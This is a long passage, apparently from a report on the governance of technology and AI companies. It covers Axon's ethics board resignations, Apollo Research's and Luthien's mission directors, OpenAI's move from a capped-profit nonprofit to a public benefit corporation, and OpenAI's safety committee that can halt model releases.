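Less than three weeks later, on June 2, 2022, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones after all. A gunman had just killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon presented the drones as an answer to school shootings. They might be kept in school ceilings until a remote operator launched one, using cameras around the building to guide it. The board had never evaluated this use. Axon told the members shortly before it told the public, and they pleaded with the company not to go ahead.

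On June 6, nine of the twelve members resigned. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had always understood their role to be advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. The company paused the project the same day. According to Balsamo's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022), Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said he had wanted to start a conversation and found it unfortunate that members had left before hearing answers to their technical questions. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had served on the board from the start, saw no emergency that could justify skipping it, because even Axon's schedule put a working product a couple of years away.

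A year of study and a clear vote had not stopped the announcement, but Axon paused the project within hours of a public resignation. Press coverage and the board's earlier public criticism probably contributed too. Members can resign only once, however, and the board disbanded soon afterwards, leaving Axon without a group of independent experts who had years of knowledge of its plans.

#### After the resignations

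In late 2022 Axon replaced the board with the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. Meanwhile, Smith was trying to persuade teachers, policymakers and the public to accept armed drones. Friedman and colleagues were able to publish their full reasoning in January 2023 because Axon had already made the project public. Later that year, The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* described the halt as temporary and reported that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones. The purchase makes it easier for Axon to arm its drones, though it doesn't prove that it will.

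Axon also returned to face recognition. On December 2, 2025, the company and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras that could recognise faces. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) called it a limited test of whether the technology was workable. The cameras compared faces with two watch lists, one of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or high-risk and another of 724 people with serious warrants. About 50 officers took part. They did not learn of matches while on patrol, because colleagues reviewed the results later, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado.

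Smith described the trial as early field research rather than a product launch, and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. The board had set stricter conditions. It wanted face recognition to work equally well across races, and no place to adopt it without an open, democratic process. Axon acknowledged in 2025 that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Edmonton's police commission had reviewed the plan in September without objecting, but Alberta's privacy regulator received the required assessment only on the day of the announcement. The regulator warned that it had not approved the trial, and the police answered that they were required to submit the assessment but not to wait for approval.

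Friedman thought a pilot was a good idea but criticised this one for lacking transparency and accountability. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a system fault also caused matching to fail for a week. By April 2026 the police commission was still expecting a report on the trial and said the police would take no further action before the report.

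Axon's 2019 promise applied only to the technology of the time, so the company did not strictly break it. But once the original board had gone, Axon could decide for itself when the technology had improved enough. Anyone who accepts a conditional commitment from a company should ask who will judge whether the condition has been met, and whether that person will still be in place when the decision is made.

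### What a disclosure committee would need

Axon's advisers could publicly criticise the drone plan because Axon had announced it. If the company had dropped the plan, or had quietly tested the drones with a friendly police force, the advisers' non-disclosure agreements would have prevented them from speaking out. AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so the most serious problems may concern systems the public doesn't know about. A disclosure committee, which has the authority to publish concerns, is meant for such cases. Schuett and colleagues do not propose one under that name, but their analysis and Axon's history suggest what it would require.

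The committee would need to receive information without having to ask for it. Axon had a good record of answering its board's questions, but the board couldn't ask about a school drone programme it didn't know existed. The company should therefore have to report new projects at fixed stages, including before it announces them. Managers may still leave out bad news, delay it or bury it in long documents. Schuett and colleagues recommend checking several sources against each other, and expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assessors. Staff can also bring concerns directly to the committee, as they could to Axon's ombudspeople.

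The right to publish would have to be in writing and override the members' non-disclosure agreements. Axon had been generous about letting its advisers speak, but a company is less likely to give permission the more damaging the criticism is. Some details should stay confidential, such as trade secrets or findings that would help someone build a weapon. If management alone decides what to remove, though, it can also remove the criticism. An outside lawyer or arbitrator could settle disputes over particular passages.

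A board's power to object in public depends partly on how many votes it needs to publish. Eight of Axon's twelve members (66.7%) opposed the pilot, which is enough under a simple majority or an exact two-thirds rule, but not under the 67% that Schuett and colleagues mention as an example of a higher threshold. Under a unanimity rule, any one of the four supporters could have blocked a statement. A committee could avoid much of this problem by letting a minority publish its own view alongside the majority's.

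Members also need protection from dismissal. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the committee's code of conduct, and never because of a decision the member made. This doesn't help if the company can abolish the whole committee. Google closed an AI ethics council in 2019, one week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. A separate legal body with its own contract is harder to abolish. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance, so it can't cut the next month's budget in response to an unwelcome ruling. A small startup could hardly afford the board's $20 million a year, but it could put a few years of modest fees into a trust.

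Finally, the rules should state what triggers the process. Axon had promised to consult its board, but when it didn't, the members had no agreed response, and their only strong option was to quit. The rules could let the committee publish if managers withhold information, skip a required consultation, or go ahead with something the committee has formally advised against. Members must be able to call a meeting themselves, because a committee that meets only at the company's request can't react to an emergency. A short notice period before publication, perhaps two weeks, would give the company a chance to fix the problem.

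Companies can object that engineers will tell a committee less if they expect to read their words in a newspaper. Axon's first advisers believed that staff were open with them because their discussions were confidential. A clear trigger for publication partly meets this objection, since everything stays confidential until the company breaks a rule it has agreed to. Schuett and colleagues expect that few companies would accept an external board with binding powers, because it would limit their own, and a committee with a right to publish would still face some of the same resistance.

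Even a well-designed committee can put pressure on a company only if bad publicity would harm it. Axon sells mainly to police agencies, some of which wanted the products its advisers opposed. Ignoring a critical report would do much more harm to an AI startup that sells to hospitals or schools, or that competes for researchers who care about safety.

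## Apollo Research and Luthien: board seats reserved for the mission

In early 2026 two small AI safety nonprofits, Apollo Research and Luthien, set out to become public benefit corporations (PBCs), and each created a board seat for a mission director, whose mandate is to put the company's mission before other considerations. Unlike Axon's advisers, who could recommend, criticise and resign, a mission director can vote on what the company does. Apollo filled its seat at once, while Luthien wrote one into its charter but left it empty.

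### Why they gave up nonprofit status

Apollo Research started in London in 2023 to test whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them. It worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations for projects without charitable status of their own. Its donors included a large foundation that recommended a grant of $2,178,700 (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research general support*). By December 2024 Apollo was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Apollo Research (2024) reported that its leaders still spent a lot of their time looking for donors who would commit to seven-figure sums year after year.

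Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion on January 20, emphasising demand rather than the shortage of donations. It expected AI companies to want more research and testing than a nonprofit could supply, and thought safety would become a large market as AI spread through the economy. It also wanted to sell software that monitors AI agents at work, and raised a seed round (a startup's first substantial investment) led by the venture firm 50Y to build it. Investors offered more money than Apollo chose to take. Apollo did not disclose the sum or how much of the company it had sold. Donors would continue to pay for some of its governance work and research.

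Jai Dhyani and Scott Wofford founded Luthien as a nonprofit to build open-source tools for controlling AI systems, according to UW CoMotion's *Luthien*, a profile on a University of Washington website. They converted it to a for-profit mainly for speed. Luthien had joined Seldon Lab, an accelerator (a short programme that helps young startups grow) running in San Francisco from January to April 2026, which required a for-profit structure. Luthien also said that grants arrived too slowly for the market it hoped to influence, and that it was still waiting for the American tax authority to decide whether donations to it would be tax-deductible.

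### What the nonprofits were owed

Donors had paid for Apollo's early research, so giving it to a new company for free would have passed its value on to investors. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that value. The valuation needed to come from outside because Apollo's leaders had an interest in both sides of the sale. Apollo did not include the price or the firm's name in its announcement, so outsiders can't judge whether the nonprofit got a fair deal.

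Apollo had been telling foundations since 2023 that it might become a PBC. It had not yet decided what would happen to the nonprofit, except that the remaining money should serve the nonprofit's mission, for example by helping other organisations learn to evaluate AI models.

Luthien had less to sort out because its founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the PBC when they set it up, so the PBC had nothing to buy from the nonprofit. Luthien dealt with existing grants case by case, after contacting each donor.

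### A third of Apollo's board

Apollo's board had three seats at the time of the conversion. The company reserved the third for a mission director, and promised to reserve the sixth too once the board grows to that size. Mission directors must be independent of Apollo and its funders. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the AI 2027 forecast of how advanced AI might develop.

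Mission directors hold a third of the seats on a board of three (one seat) or six (two seats), a quarter on a board of four, and a fifth on a board of five. At every size, the other directors can outvote them if they vote together.

The second mission seat would still make it easier to block a decision. A proposal normally needs the votes of a majority of the directors at a meeting to pass. On a board of three, Kokotajlo must persuade one of his two colleagues to vote against a plan to stop it. On a board of six, two mission directors would need only one of the other four, because a 3–3 tie defeats a proposal. To pass a proposal, they would need two of the four.

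Kokotajlo's influence also depends on who holds the other two board seats. If one director represents the founders and the other the investors, he has the deciding vote whenever they disagree. He may rarely have it if both are founders. In July 2026, Apollo Research's team page identified only Kokotajlo as a director, so it did not show who the other two were.

Apollo also did not explain in its announcement who appoints a mission director or who can dismiss one. If Apollo follows the usual rule for directors, the shareholders Kokotajlo may have to oppose could remove him. The company could prevent this by creating a separate class of shares with the sole right to fill the seat. It said in January that it was working on further governance mechanisms, but by late November its blog had no post announcing any.

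The mandate may change less than it seems to, because any director of a PBC can already give the mission a lot of weight when balancing it against profit. Apollo says the special mandate, which only the mission directors have, "enables" them to put the mission first, so it permits them to do this but does not require it.

### What a director can do without a majority

Even a director who loses every vote has powers that Axon's advisers lacked. Under Delaware law, which governs Luthien and probably Apollo, directors may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role. A director can ask for budgets, contracts and minutes, and may find in them projects that managers have not mentioned. If the company refuses, the director can sue for access in the Court of Chancery.

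A single director can also delay a decision. A Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so one refusal forces the others to meet and discuss the matter. The director can then insist that the minutes record a warning. Shareholders who later request the company's records might find the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in the MPower case lacked.

A director's last resort is to resign. Axon paused its drone project on the day nine advisers quit, and although one resignation attracts less attention than nine, Kokotajlo's would probably be noticed. He had already left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. But directors have to keep the company's secrets, so a director who resigns can usually say that they disagreed with the board but can't describe an unannounced contract or an unpublished test result. Apollo and Luthien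 are private, so unlike listed American companies, they don't have to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates.

A mission director without allies on the board cannot stop a product launch, a sale of the company or a proposal to drop PBC status, and has little recourse in court. Only shareholders can sue over how a PBC's directors balance its mission against other interests, and Delaware's supreme court held in 2008 that directors can't sue on a company's behalf merely because they sit on its board. Owning no shares makes a director more independent, but also unable to sue to enforce the mission.

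One mission director is therefore most useful when the other directors are undecided or badly informed. If the others understand the risk and want the money anyway, the mission director can do little more than delay and embarrass them.

### Apollo's customers

Charging AI companies to evaluate their models creates a different conflict for Apollo. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the conversion, describes part of its policy. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, which makes it harder for a developer to reward a friendly evaluator with an inflated fee. It refuses work if the pay depends on the result or if the work would misrepresent its findings. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in such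 an organisation must stay out of that evaluation.

These are sensible rules for a single evaluation, but much of the pressure on evaluators comes from hoping to be hired for the next one. Few companies build the most advanced models, and they can choose their testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that outside teams used their own methods to test GPT-5 for scheming, deception and other risks, in assessments that OpenAI coordinated. An evaluator that reports something damaging may still receive its full fee but lose the next contract to someone else, a problem that company auditors also face.

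The conversion made this conflict harder to manage. Apollo's first target customers for its monitoring software are companies at the forefront of developing or using AI agents. It could be evaluating a company's model while trying to sell the same company a subscription. The published norms restrict grants and investments from such a company, but not product sales to it. They also don't cover an investor in Apollo that owns shares in an AI developer. Apollo promised to build the product in a separate arm, which should help if the people who run evaluations don't depend on its sales. An independent director would be well placed to review these conflicts, though Apollo hasn't said that Kokotajlo does.

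The commercial side has grown since. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported that the company had a new San Francisco office with three people, aimed to have more than ten there by the end of the year, and planned to open a Washington office in June. The company now had a monitoring team in which researchers and product developers built on each other's work.

Some evidence suggests that Apollo will still criticise a customer. In early December 2026 its head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI was not giving promised access to Apollo's staff, who had begun a four-month assessment inside the company. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the arrangement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). An evaluator mainly worried about future contracts would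 probably have kept this quarrel private. But the quarrel was about access, and publishing a finding that could delay a profitable model would be a harder test.

### Luthien's empty seat

Luthien says it is following an approach similar to Apollo's, adapted to a younger company. Its charter authorises a "Class M" director, whom a separate Mission Guardian Entity would elect. Luthien compares this to the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. On paper, this is stronger than what Apollo has described, because an outside body would choose the director. If that body held its own class of shares, Delaware law would also prevent the other shareholders from removing the director without cause.

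Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. It introduced its governance measures with the words "we are considering", but then said that the mechanics of the seat were already in place. It does not appear to have announced a director or a guardian by December 2026.

Luthien says it is waiting because the structure can develop as the company grows. That is understandable for a company with two founders, since few good candidates would want to guard the mission of a startup that might not survive the year. But Variant argues that founders should act early, when control is easier to give up and before later investment rounds make such structures harder to add. Severens made much the same argument for Mauhn's profit cap. Luthien is also in a hurry to release a product, and critics of venture-backed safety companies expect founders in similar situations to neglect governance.

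An empty seat is also easy to abolish. If nobody holds Class M shares yet, the founders could delete the seat with their own votes, without anyone else's consent.

Both founders have signed pledges as directors and officers that commit them to the mission. Luthien did not publish the wording with its announcement. If the founders made the pledges to the company, enforcement would be up to the company, which they control.

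### Seven votes a share

They control it through Class B shares, which carry seven votes each. Suppose the founders own a fraction *f* of all the shares, and everyone else's shares carry one vote each. For every share in the company, the founders then have 7*f* votes and the others have 1 − *f*. The founders hold a majority if

7*f* > 1 − *f*, which means 8*f* > 1, or *f* > 1/8.

They can therefore outvote everyone else as long as they own more than 12.5% of the company. If they own a fraction *f* of the company, their share of the votes is 7*f* / (1 + 6*f*). The table shows how their share of the votes changes if they start with all the shares, never sell any of their own, and give new investors a fifth of the company in each round.

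| Investment rounds | Founders' share of the company | Founders' share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 88% |
| 4 | 41% | 83% |
| 6 | 26% | 71% |
| 9 | 13% | 52% |
| 10 | 11% | 46% |

Class B shares let the founders keep their majority until the tenth funding round, instead of losing it in the fourth as they would with ordinary shares. Few startups raise that many rounds. In practice the founders would lose their majority somewhat sooner, because startups also give shares to employees.

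The extra votes don't remove investors' vetoes or the company's need for cash, and founders who lost interest in the mission could use those votes to drop PBC status.

The founders could also fall out with each other. If each owned 20% of the company and outsiders owned 60%, each founder would have 41% of the votes and the outsiders 18%. Neither founder could then win a shareholder vote without the outsiders' support. If the founders were the only two directors, a disagreement would deadlock the board, and a Class M director could break the tie.

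## OpenAI from 2015 to 2025: nonprofit control and capped profits

OpenAI's founders made a stronger commitment on paper than any of the smaller companies did. Apollo's mission director can be outvoted on every board decision, whereas from 2019 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's whole business, its directors owed their duties to the mission, and investors could neither elect nor remove them. But when the directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they had to take him back, and two years later OpenAI abolished its profit cap because investors wanted ordinary shares.

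### A charity without owners

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a research nonprofit. Its founders, including Altman, Musk and Greg Brockman, did not want Google, which answers to shareholders, to be the first to build AGI. At the launch, OpenAI (2015) promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" and announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. But OpenAI (2024) later said it had received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk.

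OpenAI attached its founding certificate to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's charity regulator. Under the certificate, OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person". It had no shares, and its property was permanently dedicated to its charitable purposes. If it closed, anything left after paying its debts would go to another charity or to a government for public use.

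Under OpenAI's bylaws, the directors were the corporation's only members, and only members could elect or remove a director, so the board chose its own successors. Donors and staff had no vote. A majority of the directors at a meeting could dismiss any officer, including the chief executive, with or without a reason. OpenAI may have amended these rules before 2023, but a later investigation also concluded that the board had broad discretion to dismiss its chief executive.

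### Investors with a cap and no vote

By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors were giving. It created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could offer investors and employees a share of future profits. OpenAI (2019) described several rules that were meant to keep the nonprofit in charge:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose first duty was to OpenAI's charter, a published statement of its principles.
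- Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake.
- Only a minority of the directors could have a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.
- Each investor negotiated a cap on profits, and everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

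The charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. In 2023 Altman told Congress that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity and that the nonprofit would govern any AGI. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from opponents of OpenAI's later plans, used his testimony as key evidence.

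The cap of 100 times applied only to the first round of investors, who put in a little over $100 million and could together collect more than $10 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion after that round, later in 2019, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. By 2021, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman was saying the cap was in the "single digits", apparently for new investors.

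Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap from 100 times to 1,000 times. Three years later, press reports suggested that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, although OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, and a cap of 100 times would pass 1,000 times in the thirteenth year. The nonprofit would lose from such a change, but it needed investors' money and so was in a weak position to refuse.

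### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six board members removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Brockman off the board. The four were Sutskever and three independent directors without equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job.

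Several of those involved testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. Sutskever had spent months collecting evidence of what he considered deception and poor management, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, Newsday reported. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. She had been cautiously optimistic about the nonprofit structure when she joined, but thought it could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The directors had the right to inspect OpenAI's records, but they depended on the chief executive to tell them what was worth inspecting.

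Within days Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reversed the dismissal, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Investors also pressed for Altman's return. The staff alleged that the directors had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

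Sutskever said he regretted the decision and voted to bring Altman back. The board rehired Altman on November 21. McCauley and Toner left, and by March 2024 D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on the board. The new directors included the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, a former president of Sony Entertainment and a former head of the Gates Foundation. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried they lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

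The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the old board had acted within its discretion and described its reasons accurately, but Altman's conduct did not oblige it to remove him. WilmerHale found that the decision resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had moved fast, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Those who commissioned the review owed their seats to the old board's defeat, though the findings did not entirely favour Altman.

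### Legal power and practical power

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman without giving a reason, and no investor, employee or donor could have removed them for refusing to take him back. The new directors could join only because the old ones agreed. But the board couldn't stop employees from resigning or Microsoft from hiring them. The staff had signed agreements accepting that pursuing the mission might make their shares worthless, but those agreements didn't oblige them to keep working for a board they opposed.

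Microsoft's offer made the threat much more serious. The well-meaning directors in Weiss's example had to choose between a bad release and no product. OpenAI's directors faced a worse alternative, because most of the staff might have continued the same work inside Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's existing technology and was not controlled by a nonprofit. Even directors willing to sacrifice OpenAI for its mission could not expect its collapse to make AI development safer.

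Many people concluded that the structure had failed. A board that can't replace the chief executive does not control the company in practice, even if the bylaws give it that power. OpenAI had denied investors a vote in 2019, but it still needed Microsoft's money and computers. It had also offered employees shares to compete with startups for talent, which gave the people it depended on most a financial reason to oppose a board that put the mission first.

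On another reading, the structure worked as written. Directors with no financial stake dismissed a chief executive they had lost confidence in, when an ordinary board would have considered the share price. Employees whose wealth depended on the company then defeated them. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. In *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, Clark, Holmes and Victor reported that three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the deal to happen, or expected a lower price. When Altman returned, the sale was back on track and could involve as much as $1 billion of stock, or possibly more, according to The Information.

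The American Bazaar (2026) reported that at the 2026 trial Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and an employee, Joshua Achiam, confirmed that his was worth more than $10 million. OpenAI's valuation had risen about tenfold since 2023, so these figures overstate what the two men stood to lose that year.

Money was probably not the only motive. The staff had lost their chief executive overnight and received one sentence of explanation. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes their accusation that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". If the directors had prepared the staff and shown them the evidence, more of them might have stayed. But the structure left little room for mistakes, because the directors could keep control only if hundreds of people with valuable shares accepted their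 judgment. The legal rules worked in November 2023, but they could not on their own keep OpenAI's mission ahead of financial interests, which was why OpenAI had adopted them.

### Why investors wanted the cap removed

After ChatGPT, OpenAI needed far more capital than it had expected in 2019, and by late 2024 its investors were attaching conditions. In a court filing quoted by Not for Private Gain, OpenAI said that some investors could withdraw funding commitments, or reclaim their money with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. If OpenAI had kept its structure, it might have had to repay money it had already spent on computers and staff.

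The profit cap had once seemed almost theoretical, but by 2025 it was also within reach. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, a valuation of $300 billion in 2025 would have brought its first investors to their limit of 100 times their investment, according to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*. This somewhat overstates their gains, because each new funding round dilutes earlier investors. Later investors had lower caps.

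In May 2025, OpenAI gave a different reason for removing the profit caps. It argued that the caps had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition does make enormous profits less likely, but if profits were never going to reach the caps, investors would have lost nothing by keeping them. Their insistence on removing the caps suggests that they thought very large profits were still possible, or at least that they saw no reason to accept a limit that investors in most rival companies didn't face.

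### The plan, the reversal and the final deal

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would run and control the business, while the nonprofit would own part of the PBC and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who financed it, a restriction much like the one it had presented as a safeguard in 2019.

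The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it is based, can enforce a charity's duties in court. In April 2025 the open letter *Not for Private Gain* asked them to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. Its signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and several former OpenAI employees, among them Daniel Kokotajlo.

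The signatories objected most to the loss of a duty that public officials could enforce. Under the plan, only shareholders could sue, and they would usually want more profit. The signatories argued that no sale price could make up for this, because money could not buy comparable influence over a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. They also doubted that OpenAI deserved trust, citing its hurried safety tests and the restrictive agreements it had imposed on departing staff.

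They also argued that OpenAI's evidence of investor pressure concerned the complicated profit caps, so it had not shown why nonprofit control had to go as well. The following month OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC, but that ordinary shares would replace capped ones. The campaigners replied that the caps were now explicitly gone and that most of the other safeguards were still in doubt.

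In a letter to California's attorney general ten days after reversing its first plan, OpenAI (2025) denied breaching any charitable trust and said its critics' positions echoed those of competitors. But it needed the two attorneys general not to object to the restructuring, and they had raised the possibility of blocking it, according to *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026).

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received shares that Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued at about $130 billion. That implies about $500 billion for the whole company, divided as follows:

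| Owner | Share of the company | Approximate value, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation owns slightly less of OpenAI than Microsoft does but can appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained oversight terms, including a rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. The campaign group Not for Private Gain counted 20 concessions in all in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

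OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. Earlier filings had described AI that "safely benefits humanity". The edit drew attention but probably had little legal effect, because the 2015 certificate did not contain the word either, and since 2020 OpenAI's amended articles had defined the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The rule on safety decisions gives safety firmer legal protection than the wording of the tax filing did.

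### What the nonprofit gave up

A simplified calculation shows how the exchange of capped profits for shares affected the nonprofit. Suppose that investors and employees could together collect at most *C* under their caps, and that OpenAI eventually produces a total value of *V* for its owners. Under the old rules the nonprofit would receive nothing until *V* exceeded *C*, and *V* − *C* from then on. With 26% of the shares it receives 0.26*V* in every case. The two amounts are equal when

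*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, which means *V* = *C*/0.74, or about 1.35*C*.

If the caps added up to $1 trillion, for example, and OpenAI produced exactly that much, the nonprofit would get $260 billion from its shares and nothing under the old rules. If OpenAI produced $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $1.3 trillion from its shares, compared with $4 trillion under the old rules. The shares therefore leave the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse off if it is extremely successful. OpenAI had designed the cap for the second case, in which AGI would create far more wealth than its investors were owed.

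The Foundation can recover some of this through a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's *Our structure* calls this additional equity "significant" but gives no number. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

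David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar criticism as an expert witness for Musk. He testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value twice, in a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 and again in 2025, without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's side paid him, and his opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more.

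### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave the nonprofit $38 million before he left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to return OpenAI to a nonprofit structure, remove Altman and Brockman from the board and award the nonprofit about $130 billion.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, finding that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026).

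The deadlines barred Musk from suing over harm he had suffered before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise or whether Musk's donations had come with conditions. OpenAI denied that they had. Musk said he would appeal.

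The verdict is discouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce such a promise. OpenAI moved away from its original form gradually, and in 2021 it still had both nonprofit control and profit caps, so a donor could reasonably have waited to see whether they would last. But if a donor waits for the clearest breach, the time limit for suing may already be running from an earlier one.

As Latsonas explains, donors and the people a charity serves generally can't sue over how it uses its money, because that task belongs mainly to the attorneys general. Musk got a trial, which most donors would not, but he also owned a competitor, xAI, so OpenAI's lawyers could present the case as an attempt to sabotage a rival.

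The attorneys general achieved more through negotiation than Musk did in court, because OpenAI wanted their approval before it restructured. Now that the restructuring is complete, they would have to sue if OpenAI broke the agreement. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, promised in Delaware News (2025) that she and her Californian colleague would continue to hold OpenAI to its responsibilities, especially on safety. But they had also decided which promises OpenAI could abandon, and they let it drop the profit cap without a vote by the public, which was supposed to benefit from profits above the cap.

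## OpenAI since October 2025: a committee that can stop a release

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI drop its profit cap in October 2025, but turned several of its safety promises into obligations they can enforce in court. The most important obligation concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors who can delay or stop a model's release. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Holding back one model should be easier than dismissing him, because few employees would resign over a late product.

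### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Department of Justice (2025) put its conditions into an agreement that OpenAI signed, and Delaware published a similar list. Several of the 20 concessions bear directly on safety:

- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In other decisions they balance it against shareholders' interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation (PBC) do.
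- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. It holds these powers through special Class N shares.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
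- The company must give the Foundation the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC.

OpenAI had already adopted much of this by choice. It had kept a nonprofit in charge since 2019 and set up the committee in 2024. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs the committee, said the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

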